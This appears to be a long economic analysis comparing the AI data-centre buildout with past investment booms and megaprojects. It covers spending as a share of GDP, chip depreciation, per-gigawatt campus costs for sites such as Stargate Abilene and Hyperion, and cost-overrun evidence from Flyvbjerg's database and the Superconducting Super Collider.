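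In the 1990s, most of the spending came from firms that used technology, such as banks and shops, whereas the current boom comes mainly from firms that produce it. A bank that bought too many computers in 1999 still had its banking business, but a cloud company's main business depends on finding customers for its data centres.

Measured by the rise in spending as a share of GDP, AI would be a bigger boom than housing or telecom. Slok's comparison has hyperscalers' capex on course to rise by 2.5 percentage points of GDP between 2023 and 2027. Housing's share rose by 2.2 points over about a decade, and telecom's by 0.4 points in the late 1990s. Home building was larger as a total share, at 6.6% of GDP in 2005, compared with the roughly 3% Slok expects for hyperscalers' capex from 2027 to 2029. But most of that 6.6% wasn't part of the boom, because people build homes every year.

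That ranking changes if only American spending is counted. Slok divides the hyperscalers' worldwide spending by American GDP, while nearly all the housing spending was in the United States. If 70% of the capex is American, as Epoch AI estimates, the rise is about 1.75 percentage points, and at 80% it is 2.0. Both figures are smaller than the rise for housing, and both include spending that is still a forecast. Slok's point about speed is better supported. Between 2025 and 2027, the American part of the capex would rise by about 0.6 points a year, compared with 0.5 for housing in its fastest years.

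| Boom | Level at its highest | Rise during the boom |
|---|---|---|
| Power companies | 0.95% (1924) | 0.8 points from 1918 |
| Telecom companies | 1.2% (2000) | 0.4 points |
| Information equipment and software | 4.6% (late 2000) | about 2 points |
| Housing | 6.6% (2005) | 2.2 points |
| AI, including ordinary computing | 2.5% (late 2026) | 1.3 points above trend |

The rise column better measures how much a boom disturbs the economy, since it reflects how many workers and how much money had to move from other uses. It also indicates how far spending could fall. Home building dropped from 6.2% of GDP in early 2006 to 3.0% at the end of 2008, more than undoing the boom. AI's rise is already well above that of telecoms, but about two-thirds that of the 1990s technology boom. If it reaches 1.6 points by the end of 2026, as Furman forecasts, it will be four-fifths of the 1990s rise.

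### How long the assets last

Power plants and transmission lines from the 1920s and 1930s had useful lives of forty to fifty years, and fibre from the late 1990s still carries data more than twenty-five years later. The useful life of an AI chip is disputed. Alphabet assumes in its accounts that servers last about six years, while Princeton CITP argues that chips last one to three because newer ones quickly outclass them and heavy use wears them out.

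Dividing the cost by the lifetime gives the value that wears out each year:

| What $100 billion buys | Assumed life | Yearly depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| Power plants and lines | 40 years | $2.5 billion |
| Fibre-optic cable | 25 years | $4 billion |
| A complete AI campus | 6 years for computing, 30 for the rest | $12 billion |
| AI chips, on Alphabet's assumption | 6 years | $17 billion |
| AI chips, on Princeton CITP's longest estimate | 3 years | $33 billion |

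The campus figure uses Van Nieuwerburgh's split, in which computing hardware makes up about two-thirds of the cost. The fibre figure makes the telecom boom's spending look somewhat longer-lasting than it was, because the companies also bought switches and lasers, which went out of date much sooner than the cable.

Short lives put a ceiling on how much equipment a steady budget can support:

$$\text{largest possible stock} = \text{yearly spending} \times \text{years of life}$$

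Suppose companies spend $500 billion a year on chips that last six years. After six years, they have a stock of chips that cost $3 trillion in total, and each year's $500 billion then only replaces the chips bought six years before. If they spent the same budget on fibre that lasts twenty-five years, the network would keep growing for twenty-five years, until it had cost $12.5 trillion.

The power industry took half a century to reach that point. Ulmer's figures imply that replacing worn-out equipment took about 40% of power companies' investment in the 1920s and 95% in the 1930s, when they had almost stopped expanding. AI companies could reach it within a decade. Van Nieuwerburgh's model campus needs about $28 billion of computing hardware per gigawatt, so the 183 GW projected for the end of 2032 would hold about $5.1 trillion of hardware. Replacing that every six years would cost about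 $850 billion a year, roughly what the country now spends on all its data centres, computers and communications equipment. That would be 2.6% of today's GDP, or about 1.9% of GDP in 2032 if the economy grows by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation.

New chips, however, do more work per dollar. If computing per dollar improves by 30% a year, a company can replace the output of a six-year-old chip for about a fifth of its original price. Maintaining the same amount of computing is therefore fairly cheap, but keeping every site full of current hardware costs $850 billion. A company may feel compelled to do this if its competitors are.

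### Does full use make AI different from fibre?

Defenders of the AI buildout often point out that the fibre laid in the telecom boom sat unused, while today's data centres are full. Van Nieuwerburgh says the centres draw power at close to full capacity around the clock. Chip rental prices rose in early 2026, which wouldn't have happened if owners had many idle chips. The rise also counts against the shortest estimates of chip life, since customers who can't get new chips will pay for old ones.

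But comparing nearly full data centres with the 2.7% of fibre that was in use exaggerates the difference between the two booms. An extra strand of fibre costs very little once the trench is open, whereas a rack of AI chips costs about $4 million. No sensible company would install racks years before it needed them, so AI capacity would look well used even in a boom that was going wrong.

The full use of data centers today is also weak evidence that those still to open will fill. In March 2026, the data center capacity under construction in the United States was nearly three-quarters as large as the capacity already running. The telecom glut appeared after many companies finished networks they had started when capacity was scarce.

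Morgan Bazilian, who directs the Payne Institute at the Colorado School of Mines, is more doubtful that demand is proven. His *The AI Boom Is Becoming a Credit Bet* (2026) lists utilisation and cash generation among the signals that remain "unresolved". Cash generation matters more to lenders, because a data centre could run at full power and still disappoint its investors, as busy British railways did in the late 1840s, if competition pushed down the price of computing.

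*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) argues that the danger lies in the length of the loans. An investor may finance a data centre assuming that its chips will stay in use for many years, but newer chips or a shift in where customers need computing could end its useful life before the debt is repaid. The bonds for one Meta campus, for example, run until 2049. Fibre owners also had unsuitable debts and built before there was enough demand, but their cables were still usable when demand caught up.

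The rental price of older chips is a better warning sign of a glut than utilisation. An owner facing weak demand will cut prices to keep chips running, because the chips are already paid for and earn nothing when idle. A glut would therefore probably lower rents well before it emptied data centres. In early 2026, rents were still rising.

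## How does one AI campus compare with a chip factory, a gas terminal or an oil field?

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion. That is roughly twice the price of an advanced chip factory, and three-quarters of the roughly $55 billion that companies spent on each of Gorgon, a gas project in Australia, and the first phase of Kashagan, an oil field in Kazakhstan. Those two are the usual candidates for the most expensive industrial site ever built. Some AI campuses now under construction will probably cost more, but this is hard to tell from the announced prices because many leave out the chips.

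### What a gigawatt costs

Scaling up Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt model campus gives these costs:

| Part of the campus | 1 GW | 2 GW | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land, building and cooling | $11 billion | $22 billion | 27% |
| Power connection | $2 billion | $4 billion | 5% |
| Computing equipment | $28 billion | $56 billion | 68% |
| Total | $41 billion | $82 billion | |

The power connection includes substations, transmission upgrades and the link to the grid, but not power stations. For the first version of Hyperion, Meta's campus in Louisiana, the utility Entergy planned three gas-fired plants costing $3 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Gorgon's cost, by contrast, includes the wells and pipelines that feed it.

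Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the electricity that reaches the computing equipment. Of this, $26 billion is for computing and $12 billion is for construction. Van Nieuwerburgh instead counts all the power the site draws, including cooling. Per gigawatt of IT power, Van Nieuwerburgh's model campus costs $49 billion, about 30% more than Epoch AI's figure. The site costs below use Epoch AI's figures. Using Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate would raise them by about 30%.

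### The campuses

Stargate Abilene, in Texas, is the first large site in OpenAI's Stargate programme. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Builders began clearing land at the end of May 2024, and the first of eight identical buildings was running 16 months later, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Each building adds 103 megawatts of capacity and $3.9 billion in cost. Oracle said in September 2026 that it had delivered six, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two started up around the beginning of November.

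Hyperion is larger and is taking longer to build. Meta began clearing land in December 2024, and the site still had no working computers in November 2026. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects 1.1 GW by the end of 2028 and 2.1 GW a year later. Both dates depend on when Entergy finishes the gas plants.

The largest campus planned for this decade is Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which should reach 2.26 GW in the second quarter of 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. The largest in operation is Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. It had reached 1.25 GW by late November 2026, also according to Epoch AI.

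| Campus | IT power | Cost with chips | Construction | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | 0.82 GW | $31 billion | May 2024 to November 2026 | $13 billion |
| Colossus 2, so far | 1.25 GW | $47 billion | Early 2025 to November 2026 | $27 billion |
| Hyperion, first 2 GW | 2.06 GW | $78 billion | December 2024 to end of 2029 | $16 billion |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 2.26 GW | $86 billion | 2023 to mid-2028 | $18 billion |

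The Colossus 2 and Fairwater costs are estimates, calculated by multiplying each site's power by $38 billion per gigawatt. SpaceXAI had a head start in Memphis because it moved into an existing warehouse.

### Why Hyperion has so many prices

In October 2025, Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl set up a joint venture to build Hyperion, which Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft says will cost about $30 billion for 2 GW. That is $15 billion per gigawatt, little more than a third of the $41 billion per gigawatt in the same draft. The $30 billion almost certainly covers only the buildings and power equipment, while Meta buys the chips separately. For 2 GW, the model campus costs $26 billion without computing equipment, close to the $30 billion for Hyperion, and $82 billion with it, close to Epoch AI's $78 billion.

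Dividing a campus's price by its capacity in gigawatts is therefore a quick way to tell whether the price includes chips. A price of about $10–15 billion per gigawatt must exclude them, while one of $40–50 billion includes them.

| Figure for Hyperion | Capacity | Per gigawatt | Chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion, joint venture | 2 GW | $15 billion | No |
| Over $50 billion, Meta's commitment | 5 GW | $10 billion | No |
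| $78 billion, Epoch AI | 2.06 GW | $38 billion | Yes |
| $200 billion, press | 5 GW | $40 billion | Yes |
| Over $250 billion, press | 5 GW | $50 billion | Yes |

The $50 billion comes from Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*, a state announcement of Hyperion's expansion to 5 GW of IT power. The $200 billion comes from The Next Web, and the $250 billion from Gerke's *Hyperion-Campus*. If both figures cover the full 5 GW, they are close to the two cost models' estimates of $190 billion and about $245 billion. The Chinese journalist 李, in *Meta再砸400亿美元，加码路易斯安那州数据中心*, gives 2036 as the completion date for the expanded campus.

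The same cost-per-gigawatt test works on other announcements. *OpenAI is spending $30 billion on a new mega 3.2 GW data* (Collins, 2026) describes a campus in Georgia that comes to only $9 billion per gigawatt. That is too little to include chips, so OpenAI's total cost will be several times higher once it buys them. A total is hard to interpret without a capacity. *NextEra and Brookfield plan a $100bn data campus in Kentucky* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a price of up to $100 billion, which would buy about 2.4 GW with chips or nearly 8 GW without them.

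### The industrial sites

The figures for older sites also need some care, because companies often announce several plants as a single investment. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, started building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. By March 2025 it planned to invest $165 billion in the site, but that total covered six factories, two packaging plants and a research centre. An earlier plan put three factories at $65 billion, and the average of about $22 billion per factory is a better figure to compare with one AI campus.

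| Site | Cost at the time | Construction | Output | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Fab 18, Taiwan, first three phases | $17 billion (budget) | 2018 to 2021 | Over 1 million wafers a year | $5 billion |
| TSMC Arizona, first factory | About $22 billion | 2021 to 2024 | About 240,000 wafers a year | $6 billion |
| Yamal gas terminal, Russia | $27 billion | 2013 to 2018 | 16.5 million tonnes a year | $5 billion |
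| Gorgon gas project, Australia | $54 billion | 2009 to 2017 | 15.6 million tonnes a year | $7 billion |
| Tengiz oil field expansion, Kazakhstan | About $48 billion | 2016 to 2025 | 260,000 barrels a day | $6 billion |
| Kashagan oil field, first phase | About $55 billion | 2004 to 2016 | About 400,000 barrels a day | $4 billion |

(A wafer is the silicon disc on which a factory makes hundreds of chips. Gas terminals cool natural gas until it becomes liquid, so that ships can carry it.)

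Kashagan and Gorgon both cost far more than their owners had planned, and Kashagan's pipelines failed within weeks of the first oil. Some estimates for Kashagan exceed $100 billion, apparently because they include later phases that the companies haven't built. Adjusted for consumer prices, Gorgon cost nearly $80 billion in today's money and Kashagan's first phase about $85 billion.

Annual spending is much higher at AI campuses than at any of these other sites. Abilene's $13 billion a year is nearly twice Gorgon's $7 billion, or about a quarter more than Gorgon's figure in today's prices, $10 billion. Colossus 2's annual spending is by far the highest.

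Most of that lead, however, comes from buying chips. Construction alone at Abilene cost about $10 billion, or $4 billion a year, less than half of Gorgon's rate in today's prices. For Hyperion it is about $5 billion a year. The builders put up large sheds with extensive electrical and cooling equipment, and then other firms deliver racks of finished chips worth twice as much as the building. At Abilene, the first racks arrived in June 2025, and Epoch AI thinks the building was fully running three months later. Gorgon could not have turned $2 billion or $3 billion into working equipment in a single summer.

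A campus can also start earning before it is finished. Abilene's first building was in use while several of the others still had no cooling equipment. Gorgon could not sell any gas until it had wells, a pipeline, a processing plant, storage tanks and a jetty, which took more than six years. Campus developers can also change their plans more cheaply than an oil company, which can't move its oil field. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but moved that capacity elsewhere, and that Microsoft took the adjacent 900 MW site.

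Output is hard to compare in physical units, but revenue allows a rough comparison. OpenAI's 2025 cloud bill came to about $13 billion per gigawatt. A $41 billion campus charging that rate would bring in revenue equal to its cost in a little over three years, before paying for electricity and staff. Gorgon's gas sells for about $8 billion a year at $10 per million British thermal units, so Gorgon needs nearly seven years of sales to match its cost. Kashagan needs between five and six years at $70 a barrel. The campus looks like the better investment on this measure, but Gorgon can keep selling gas long after the campus has to replace its chips.

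### When will a campus be the costliest site ever built?

The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold growth a year, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI measures capacity by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. The record was about 80,000 in August 2024 and is now nearly 1.5 million, at Colossus 2. The trend is fitted to only ten records, and when Epoch AI varied the data to allow for errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year.

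Cost grows more slowly than capacity because computing keeps getting cheaper. Newer chips do more work per watt, while their price per watt has hardly changed, so the cost of a campus roughly follows its power. Epoch AI found that the record for power at one site doubles every ten months, or 2.3-fold a year. Computing per dollar must therefore have improved by about 43% a year:

$$\text{growth in cost} = \frac{\text{growth in computing}}{\text{growth in computing per dollar}} \approx \frac{3.3}{1.43} \approx 2.3 \text{ times a year}$$

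Starting from Colossus 2's $47 billion in November 2026, the time until a campus reaches a given cost is

$$\text{months} = 10 \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{\text{target cost}}{47 \text{ billion}}\right)$$

If the trend continues, an AI campus would reach $55 billion, the cost of Kashagan at the time, in about two months, and $85 billion, its cost in today's money, in nearly nine months. It would pass the unadjusted record in early 2027 and the inflation-adjusted one in August. Ignoring the falling cost of computing would bring the second date forward only to May, because AI campuses are already so close to the record.

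The sites under construction are running behind that trend. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected Hyperion and another campus to restore the trend when they opened around the turn of the year, but has since pushed back its estimate for Hyperion by about a year. Colossus 2 should grow to 1.53 GW in 2027 at a cost of about $58 billion, more than Gorgon or Kashagan cost in the money of the day. In the spring of 2028, Fairwater Wisconsin would reach $86 billion, roughly the cost of Kashagan in today's money.

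These dates are approximate because Epoch AI expects about a fifth of its power estimates to be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4. An error of that size shifts the trend's crossing date by five months. Using Van Nieuwerburgh's higher cost figures, Colossus 2 has already cost $61 billion, which exceeds the unadjusted record.

The projects rank quite differently as a share of national output. Gorgon's total cost was between 3% and 4% of Australia's annual GDP, and Kashagan's was nearly a quarter of Kazakhstan's GDP in 2013, though foreign companies paid for much of both. Fairwater Wisconsin will cost 0.26% of American GDP. K-25, the wartime uranium plant at Oak Ridge, took less time to build and cost 0.22% of American GDP in 1945, a share equal to about $74 billion now.

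### Who pays for a single site

Oil and gas companies have long shared the cost of sites too large for one owner. Chevron split Gorgon, an Australian gas project, with ExxonMobil, Shell and several Japanese utilities, and a consortium of international companies and Kazakhstan's state oil company owns Kashagan. Meta similarly sold 80% of the Hyperion venture to Blue Owl. Borrowing against a single site also predates AI campuses. In 2012 the owners of Ichthys, another Australian gas project, borrowed $20 billion toward a $34 billion budget, and their lenders relied on customers' agreements to buy gas for about fifteen years.

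Hyperion's venture borrowed $27 billion, which is about 90% of the $30 billion cost without chips but only 35% of the full $78 billion with them. Debt covered 59% of the cost at Ichthys, so Hyperion looks much riskier only if the chips are left out. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that the hyperscalers generally buy computing equipment with their own money and use outside debt for buildings and power. This division is sensible because the debt finances the assets that last longer.

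But the contracts are weaker than those behind a gas terminal, because Meta has promised to stay for only four years. It has signed up for five successive four-year leases starting in 2029, and can leave part or all of the campus at the end of each one. If it leaves and the property sells for less than a guaranteed minimum, Meta must pay the difference. Lenders therefore depend on Meta's ability to pay, much as lenders to a gas terminal depend on its customers.

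An AI campus puts about two-thirds of its cost into equipment that lasts about six years, which no gas terminal or oil field has done. Chip factories come closest, because manufacturing tools make up most of their cost and TSMC writes them off over five years. But a chipmaker can keep using old tools for decades to make simpler chips for cars and appliances, and TSMC still runs factories from the 1990s. Old AI chips have fewer other uses, and they take electricity that could run new ones, so when power is scarce, an owner may be better off scrapping an old chip that still works.

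## Do the overruns and delays of past megaprojects foretell those of AI?

Most projects as large as Gorgon and Kashagan go over budget, as those two did. AI campuses will probably stay closer to their construction budgets, because builders put up the same hall many times and buy most of the contents from factories. Past projects are a better guide to AI campuses' delays, which come mainly from power supply, than to their overruns.

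### What the record shows

The best-known evidence on overruns comes from Bent Flyvbjerg, a professor of management at Oxford, who began a database of 258 transport projects in the 1990s. It now covers more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries. Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner published the results in the 2023 book *How Big Things Get Done*. According to extracts from the book in Friedemann's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*, only 8.5% of projects met both their budget and their schedule, and only 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits.

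The 8.5% figure makes budget overruns look more common than they are. In *When IT Projects Go Wild*, Percival reports that a later paper from the same group covers 5,360 information technology (IT) projects, of which only 41% went over budget. If all those projects are in the database, IT alone accounts for about 3,200 projects that kept to budget, a fifth of all the projects in the database. Many of the other 91.5% must therefore have been late rather than over budget.

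Flyvbjerg measures cost overruns, adjusted for inflation, against the budget at the final decision to build. Average overruns differ greatly by project type. The energy figures below come from Inside Climate News' *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles*, and the figures for IT, nuclear waste and the Olympics come from Lin's *The Sobering Reality of Project Cost Overruns*.

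| Project type | Mean cost overrun |
|---|---|
| Nuclear waste storage | 238% |
| Olympic Games | 157% |
| Nuclear power plants | 120% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% |
| IT | 73% |
| Rail (first 258 projects only) | 45% |
| Fossil fuel power plants | 16% |
| Wind farms | 13% |
| Transmission lines | 8% |
| Solar farms | 1% |

An average can be a poor guide to a typical project. In the book's data, 18% of IT projects went at least 50% over budget, and those projects averaged 447% over. The average for the remaining 82% must then be

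$$\frac{73 - 0.18 \times 447}{0.82} \approx -9\%$$

so most IT projects, taken together, came in slightly under budget, and a minority of disasters produced the 73%.

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2026), in *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, fitted these disasters with a curve in which the share of projects exceeding a given cost ratio $x$ falls as $x^{-\alpha}$. For IT, they found an $\alpha$ of 0.92, so doubling $x$ makes such projects only $2^{0.92} \approx 1.9$ times rarer. Because the size of the overruns grows faster than their frequency falls, the average tends to keep rising as the sample grows. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*, had found a mean overrun of 27% in 1,471 IT projects. The jump to 73% fits that pattern, though the two samples may also differ in other ways.

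### Why budgets fail

Flyvbjerg partly blames optimism for overruns and delays. People plan for the best case and forget how long similar work took last time. In one experiment described in the book, people named a date by which they were 99% sure of finishing a task, and only 45% of them met it.

Planners also deliberately understate costs to get projects approved. Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, wrote that in civic projects "the first budget is really just a down payment". Once construction is far enough along, politicians find it hard to refuse the money to finish it.

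One-off design makes both problems worse. A nuclear plant has thousands of parts made for that plant alone, so its builders get little practice and can't test a cheap early version. It also takes many years to build, which leaves more time for an election, a recession or an accident to interfere. Solar farms do well because workers install the same factory-made panel again and again. The designers of the Empire State Building similarly made its floors as alike as they could, and it cost $41 million against an estimate of $50 million.

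### Forecasting from similar projects

Flyvbjerg's remedy is reference class forecasting, in which a planner looks up how far similar finished projects went over budget and adds a matching allowance to the new estimate. A planner willing to accept a one-in-five chance of an overrun adds the percentage overrun that only a fifth of those projects exceeded. The planner adjusts the result only where there is good evidence that the new project differs from the others.

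The psychologist Daniel Kahneman learned from writing a textbook why it helps to compare a project with similar past ones. He and some colleagues expected to finish the book in two years. One of them, asked about comparable teams, couldn't recall any that had taken less than seven years, and the book ended up taking eight.

Governments use the method. *Nuclear Power Stations*, from the UK's National Infrastructure Commission, presents research that applies it to reactors. The allowances can vary widely even within one class of project. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) lists 3–44% for standard civil engineering and 6–66% for non-standard work.

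Even when a project has no precedent, planners can estimate its overruns from those of other kinds of projects. A Swedish official asked Flyvbjerg what it would cost to dismantle the country's nuclear plants, and he at first replied that there was no data. The official proposed using the overruns of roads and railways as a minimum, since dismantling reactors was unlikely to be easier. Flyvbjerg (2025) tells this story in *The Uniqueness Trap* as a warning to managers who think that nobody else's experience applies to them.

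### Objections to the data

The engineering researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui attacked this work in 2018, using terms such as "fake news". They argued that measuring from the decision to build inflates overruns, and preferred to measure from the later budget in the construction contract. They also objected that the sample doesn't represent all projects and that outsiders can't inspect it.

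In their reply, *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) defend measuring overruns from the earlier starting point because it shows whether the people who approved a project knew what it would cost. The contract budget is better for judging the builder. That seems right, so neither figure is the true overrun. They concede that the sample isn't representative, but think it makes the average project look better than it is, because managers with bad results are less willing to share them. Confidentiality agreements keep much of the data closed, so readers have to take that on trust.

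Valila (2024), in *Forecast Errors and Welfare Conclusions Based on the Flyvbjerg Database*, makes a different objection. The database records construction costs and first-year use, so it can show that projects cost more and attract fewer users than planners expected, but not that they were a waste of money. In simulations using the average errors from about 1,600 projects, benefits still exceeded costs in 87.5% of cases. The simulations leave out running costs, among other things, so the percentage means little. Even so, an AI campus could likewise go well over budget and make a profit.

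Independent data give the averages some support. The Boston University Institute for Global Sustainability (2025) compiled its own data on 662 energy projects in 83 countries and found that, on average, they cost 40% more than planned and finished almost two years late. The mean cost overrun for nuclear plants was 102.5%, not far from Flyvbjerg's 120%.

### The Superconducting Super Collider

Rising costs usually delay large projects without ending them. The best-known American exception is the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in a planned 54-mile tunnel south of Dallas, where physicists would have collided protons to study what they are made of.

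KHOU, a Houston television station, gives an initial estimate of $3 billion for the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC). The Energy Department's figure was $4.4 billion when President Reagan endorsed the collider in January 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). Many accounts start from $5.3 billion. *Risks and Benefits of Building the SSC* (1988), a Congressional Budget Office study, shows that the $4.4 billion and $5.3 billion figures are the same estimate, the first in 1988 prices and the second with expected inflation added.

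| Date | Estimate | Whose |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | $5.3 billion | Energy Department, with inflation |
| 1989 | $5.9 billion | Energy Department |
| September 1990 | $8.25 billion | Energy Department, after a redesign |
| 1990 | $8.6 billion | Advisory panel of physicists |
| Autumn 1990 | $11.8 billion | Energy Department, internal |
| June 1993 | Over $11 billion | General Accounting Office (GAO) |
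| August 1993 | $11–15 billion | Press |

In 1989 a senior Energy Department official said that the government would build the Superconducting Super Collider for $5.9 billion or not at all, according to AIP's *Looking Back* (1993). The estimate rose by 40% the next year, after changes to the design and a review of labour costs. Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb say that the physicists' original choice of a collision energy, almost three times that of Europe's later Large Hadron Collider, added billions to the cost.

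Congress then tried to limit the total by capping yearly funding, but GAO's *Federal Research* (1993) found that the caps would stretch out the work and add $1.6–2.4 billion. The official total of $8.25 billion also left out $1.2 billion that the department expected others to pay. Adding that $1.2 billion and the low estimate for the delay gives just over $11 billion, assuming no new technical problems.

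The overrun was 108% if measured from $5.3 billion to $11 billion, but only 33% if measured from $8.25 billion. The project illustrates the dispute between Flyvbjerg and the critics over which estimate to use as the baseline, since Congress first voted for construction when the estimate was still below $6 billion.

That 1989 vote was 330–93 in the House of Representatives (Los Angeles Times, *House Approves Money to Build Super Collider*). In 1992 the House voted 231–181 against the collider, but the Senate backed it 62–32 and the money survived (doc.surf, *Superconducting Super Collider*). The House voted again to end it in June 1993, by 280–150, but the senators and House members negotiating the final budget put back $640 million. On 19 October the House rejected their compromise, 282–143, and told its negotiators to close the project down (AIP, *Back to the Precipice*, 1993). The government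 had spent about $2 billion, and the collider was 20% complete (Time, *The $2 Billion Hole*).

The collider's full $11 billion cost was only 0.16% of one year's GDP. The same share of GDP today would be $53 billion, the price of a 1.3 GW AI campus. But the federal deficit was around $300 billion, and many new members of Congress had promised to cut spending. AIP counts 81 of the 113 newcomers who voted as opposing the collider, though the House would still have rejected it 201–111 without any newcomers' votes.

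Opponents also pointed out that foreign governments had offered little money and that the project's managers couldn't show accurately what they had spent. Physics Today's *A Bridge Too Far* (2016) concludes that the collider was more than American particle physicists could manage, and that they could more easily have built a smaller one.

The collider's rising estimate threatened the project because the remaining cost did not fall as Congress spent money. After spending $2 billion, Congress still faced a bill of about $9 billion, far more than the 1987 estimate for the whole project. A company in that position can compare the remaining cost with expected revenue. The collider would never earn revenue, so its supporters could justify the $9 billion only by the value of the physics, which few members of Congress could judge.

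There was also no rival to fear once the Cold War had ended. Wartime urgency had kept the Manhattan Project going despite a far larger overrun, and Apollo also lost its funding after the United States beat the Soviet Union to the Moon.

Even so, a project without revenue can survive if enough politicians need it. The space station was more expensive than the collider and its estimate was also rising, yet it escaped cancellation in the House by one vote that year, according to *Big Science and the Large Hadron Collider* (2011). The station supported more jobs in more places. Twenty-five other states had competed with Texas for the collider, and after they lost, their representatives had much less reason to fund it.

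### Which class does an AI campus belong to?

Most of an AI campus resembles the projects that keep to budget. At Stargate Abilene, seven copies of the first building followed it, an average of two months apart. Crews worked on several at once, so the pace wasn't due only to practice, but a single reactor would be much harder to divide up this way. The chips arrive in finished racks, at prices the owner usually knows when ordering.

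The record of IT projects is a poor guide to AI data centres, although both involve computing. Custom software, changing goals and staff who resist new systems probably cause much of the overrun in IT projects. Data centre builders follow a physical design and don't need to persuade office workers to use what they build.

Only part of the power supply belongs in the risky class. Fossil fuel plants average 16% over budget and transmission lines 8%. At the average rate, the $3 billion gas plants for Meta's Hyperion campus would cost about $500 million extra, which is less than 1% of Hyperion's cost including chips. New nuclear plants would be riskier. Size may also add some risk, because the Boston University study found overruns especially common in energy projects above 1,561 megawatts, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Investment risk highest for nuclear power, lowest for solar*. Unlike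 a large reactor, though, a large campus can open one building at a time.

Here is a forecast for a 1 GW campus with a budget of $41 billion, using wind farms as the hopeful class and nuclear plants as the gloomy one:

| Where the overrun applies | Wind farms (13%) | Nuclear plants (120%) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole campus | $46 billion | $90 billion |
| Building and power connection, $13 billion | $43 billion | $57 billion |
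| Power connection alone, $2 billion | $41 billion | $43 billion |

The middle row is the fairest comparison, because construction overruns have little to do with the price of chips. In that row, the campus would cost 38% more than planned if its construction overran like a nuclear plant's, but only 4% more if it overran like a wind farm's. An overrun closer to 4% seems more likely if the builder has used the design before. Higher chip prices could still raise the cost, but they would do so for every buyer at once.

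Delay could cost more than any of this. Nuclear plants take 65% longer to build than planned on average, and a similar overrun would make a one-gigawatt campus planned for two years almost 16 months late. At OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13 billion per gigawatt a year, the owner would miss about $17 billion of revenue. Most of that revenue is only postponed if the owner hasn't bought the chips yet, but chips already sitting in a warehouse would lose nearly $5 billion in value a year, assuming a six-year life.

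### What has happened so far

There is little public evidence on whether AI campuses have kept to their budgets. Epoch AI now tracks 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing, but it calculates their costs largely from their power capacity, and satellite images don't show whether a builder overspent. Published prices are also inconclusive because they can change with a project's size. Hyperion's price without chips rose from $30 billion to over $50 billion, but the increase paid for an expansion from 2 GW to 5 GW.

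Dates are easier to check, and they are also mixed. Abilene took about 29 months. Hyperion is waiting for its gas plants and has slipped by about a year, so its first gigawatt is taking a third longer than Epoch AI had expected, half the average delay for a nuclear plant. Two campuses are too few to establish a pattern, and Hyperion's delay is measured against Epoch AI's outside estimate, not Meta's own deadline.

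Announced capacity is a much less reliable number. FXStreet's *148 gigawatts announced, 12 running* (2026) reports that the industry has announced 148 GW of large data centres since the start of 2024, of which 12.3 GW were operating in September 2026 and 20.6 GW were under construction. A campus announced in 2025 would rarely be finished by now, so FXStreet is too harsh in treating the 8% already running as a warning about finance. The 78% not yet under construction is more worrying, though some of those sites are also new. Oxford Smith School's *The Great AI Infrastructure Buildout* (2026) likewise describes a "stark disconnect" between announcements and construction.

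Sceptics make stronger claims. Where's Your Ed At's *Where Are All The Data Centers* contrasts two figures: Wood Mackenzie counted 25 GW joining the development pipeline in late 2025, while the property firm CBRE found about 2.5 GW of newly occupied capacity in the main markets. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because Abilene, Hyperion and several other giant campuses are outside those markets. How Money Works' video *50% Of AI Data Centers Have Quietly Been Cancelled Or "Delayed"* repeats a report that nearly half of the American data centres planned for 2026 face delay or cancellation. Even if that is accurate, it combines cancelled projects, which add no computing power, with delayed ones, some of which may open only a few months late, a small problem for their owners.

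Residents' opposition, which the video also mentions, is more likely to cancel a site than to raise its cost. A company needs local permits and often a utility's agreement before it can build much, so opponents have the most power while the company has spent little. The politics partly resemble the collider's. People near a data centre put up with the noise and the demand for power, while most of the benefit goes to customers elsewhere, and the finished buildings employ few people for their price. But the House ended the whole collider project in 1993, whereas a developer can respond to a council's rejection by trying another county or state, with a delay of some months.

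Developers often pursue several sites for each one they need because they know that many will fail, so forecasts have to allow for projects that are never built. Van Nieuwerburgh assumes that 226.9 GW of planned American capacity will never be completed, which is more than the 183 GW projected to be finished by the end of 2032. If those two figures and the 118 GW due after 2032 make up the whole pipeline, the uncompleted share is 43%. Building that share would cost another $9.3 trillion at $41 billion per gigawatt, so counting every announced project would nearly double the projected spending of $10.3 trillion.

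## How much have governments committed to AI relative to national output?

Outside the Gulf states, none of the governments below has committed more than about 0.4% of GDP a year in public money to AI, and most have committed less than 0.1%. Headline figures of 3% or more combine private pledges, foreign money and many years of spending. The United States has the world's largest AI buildout, but its government pays for very little of it directly.

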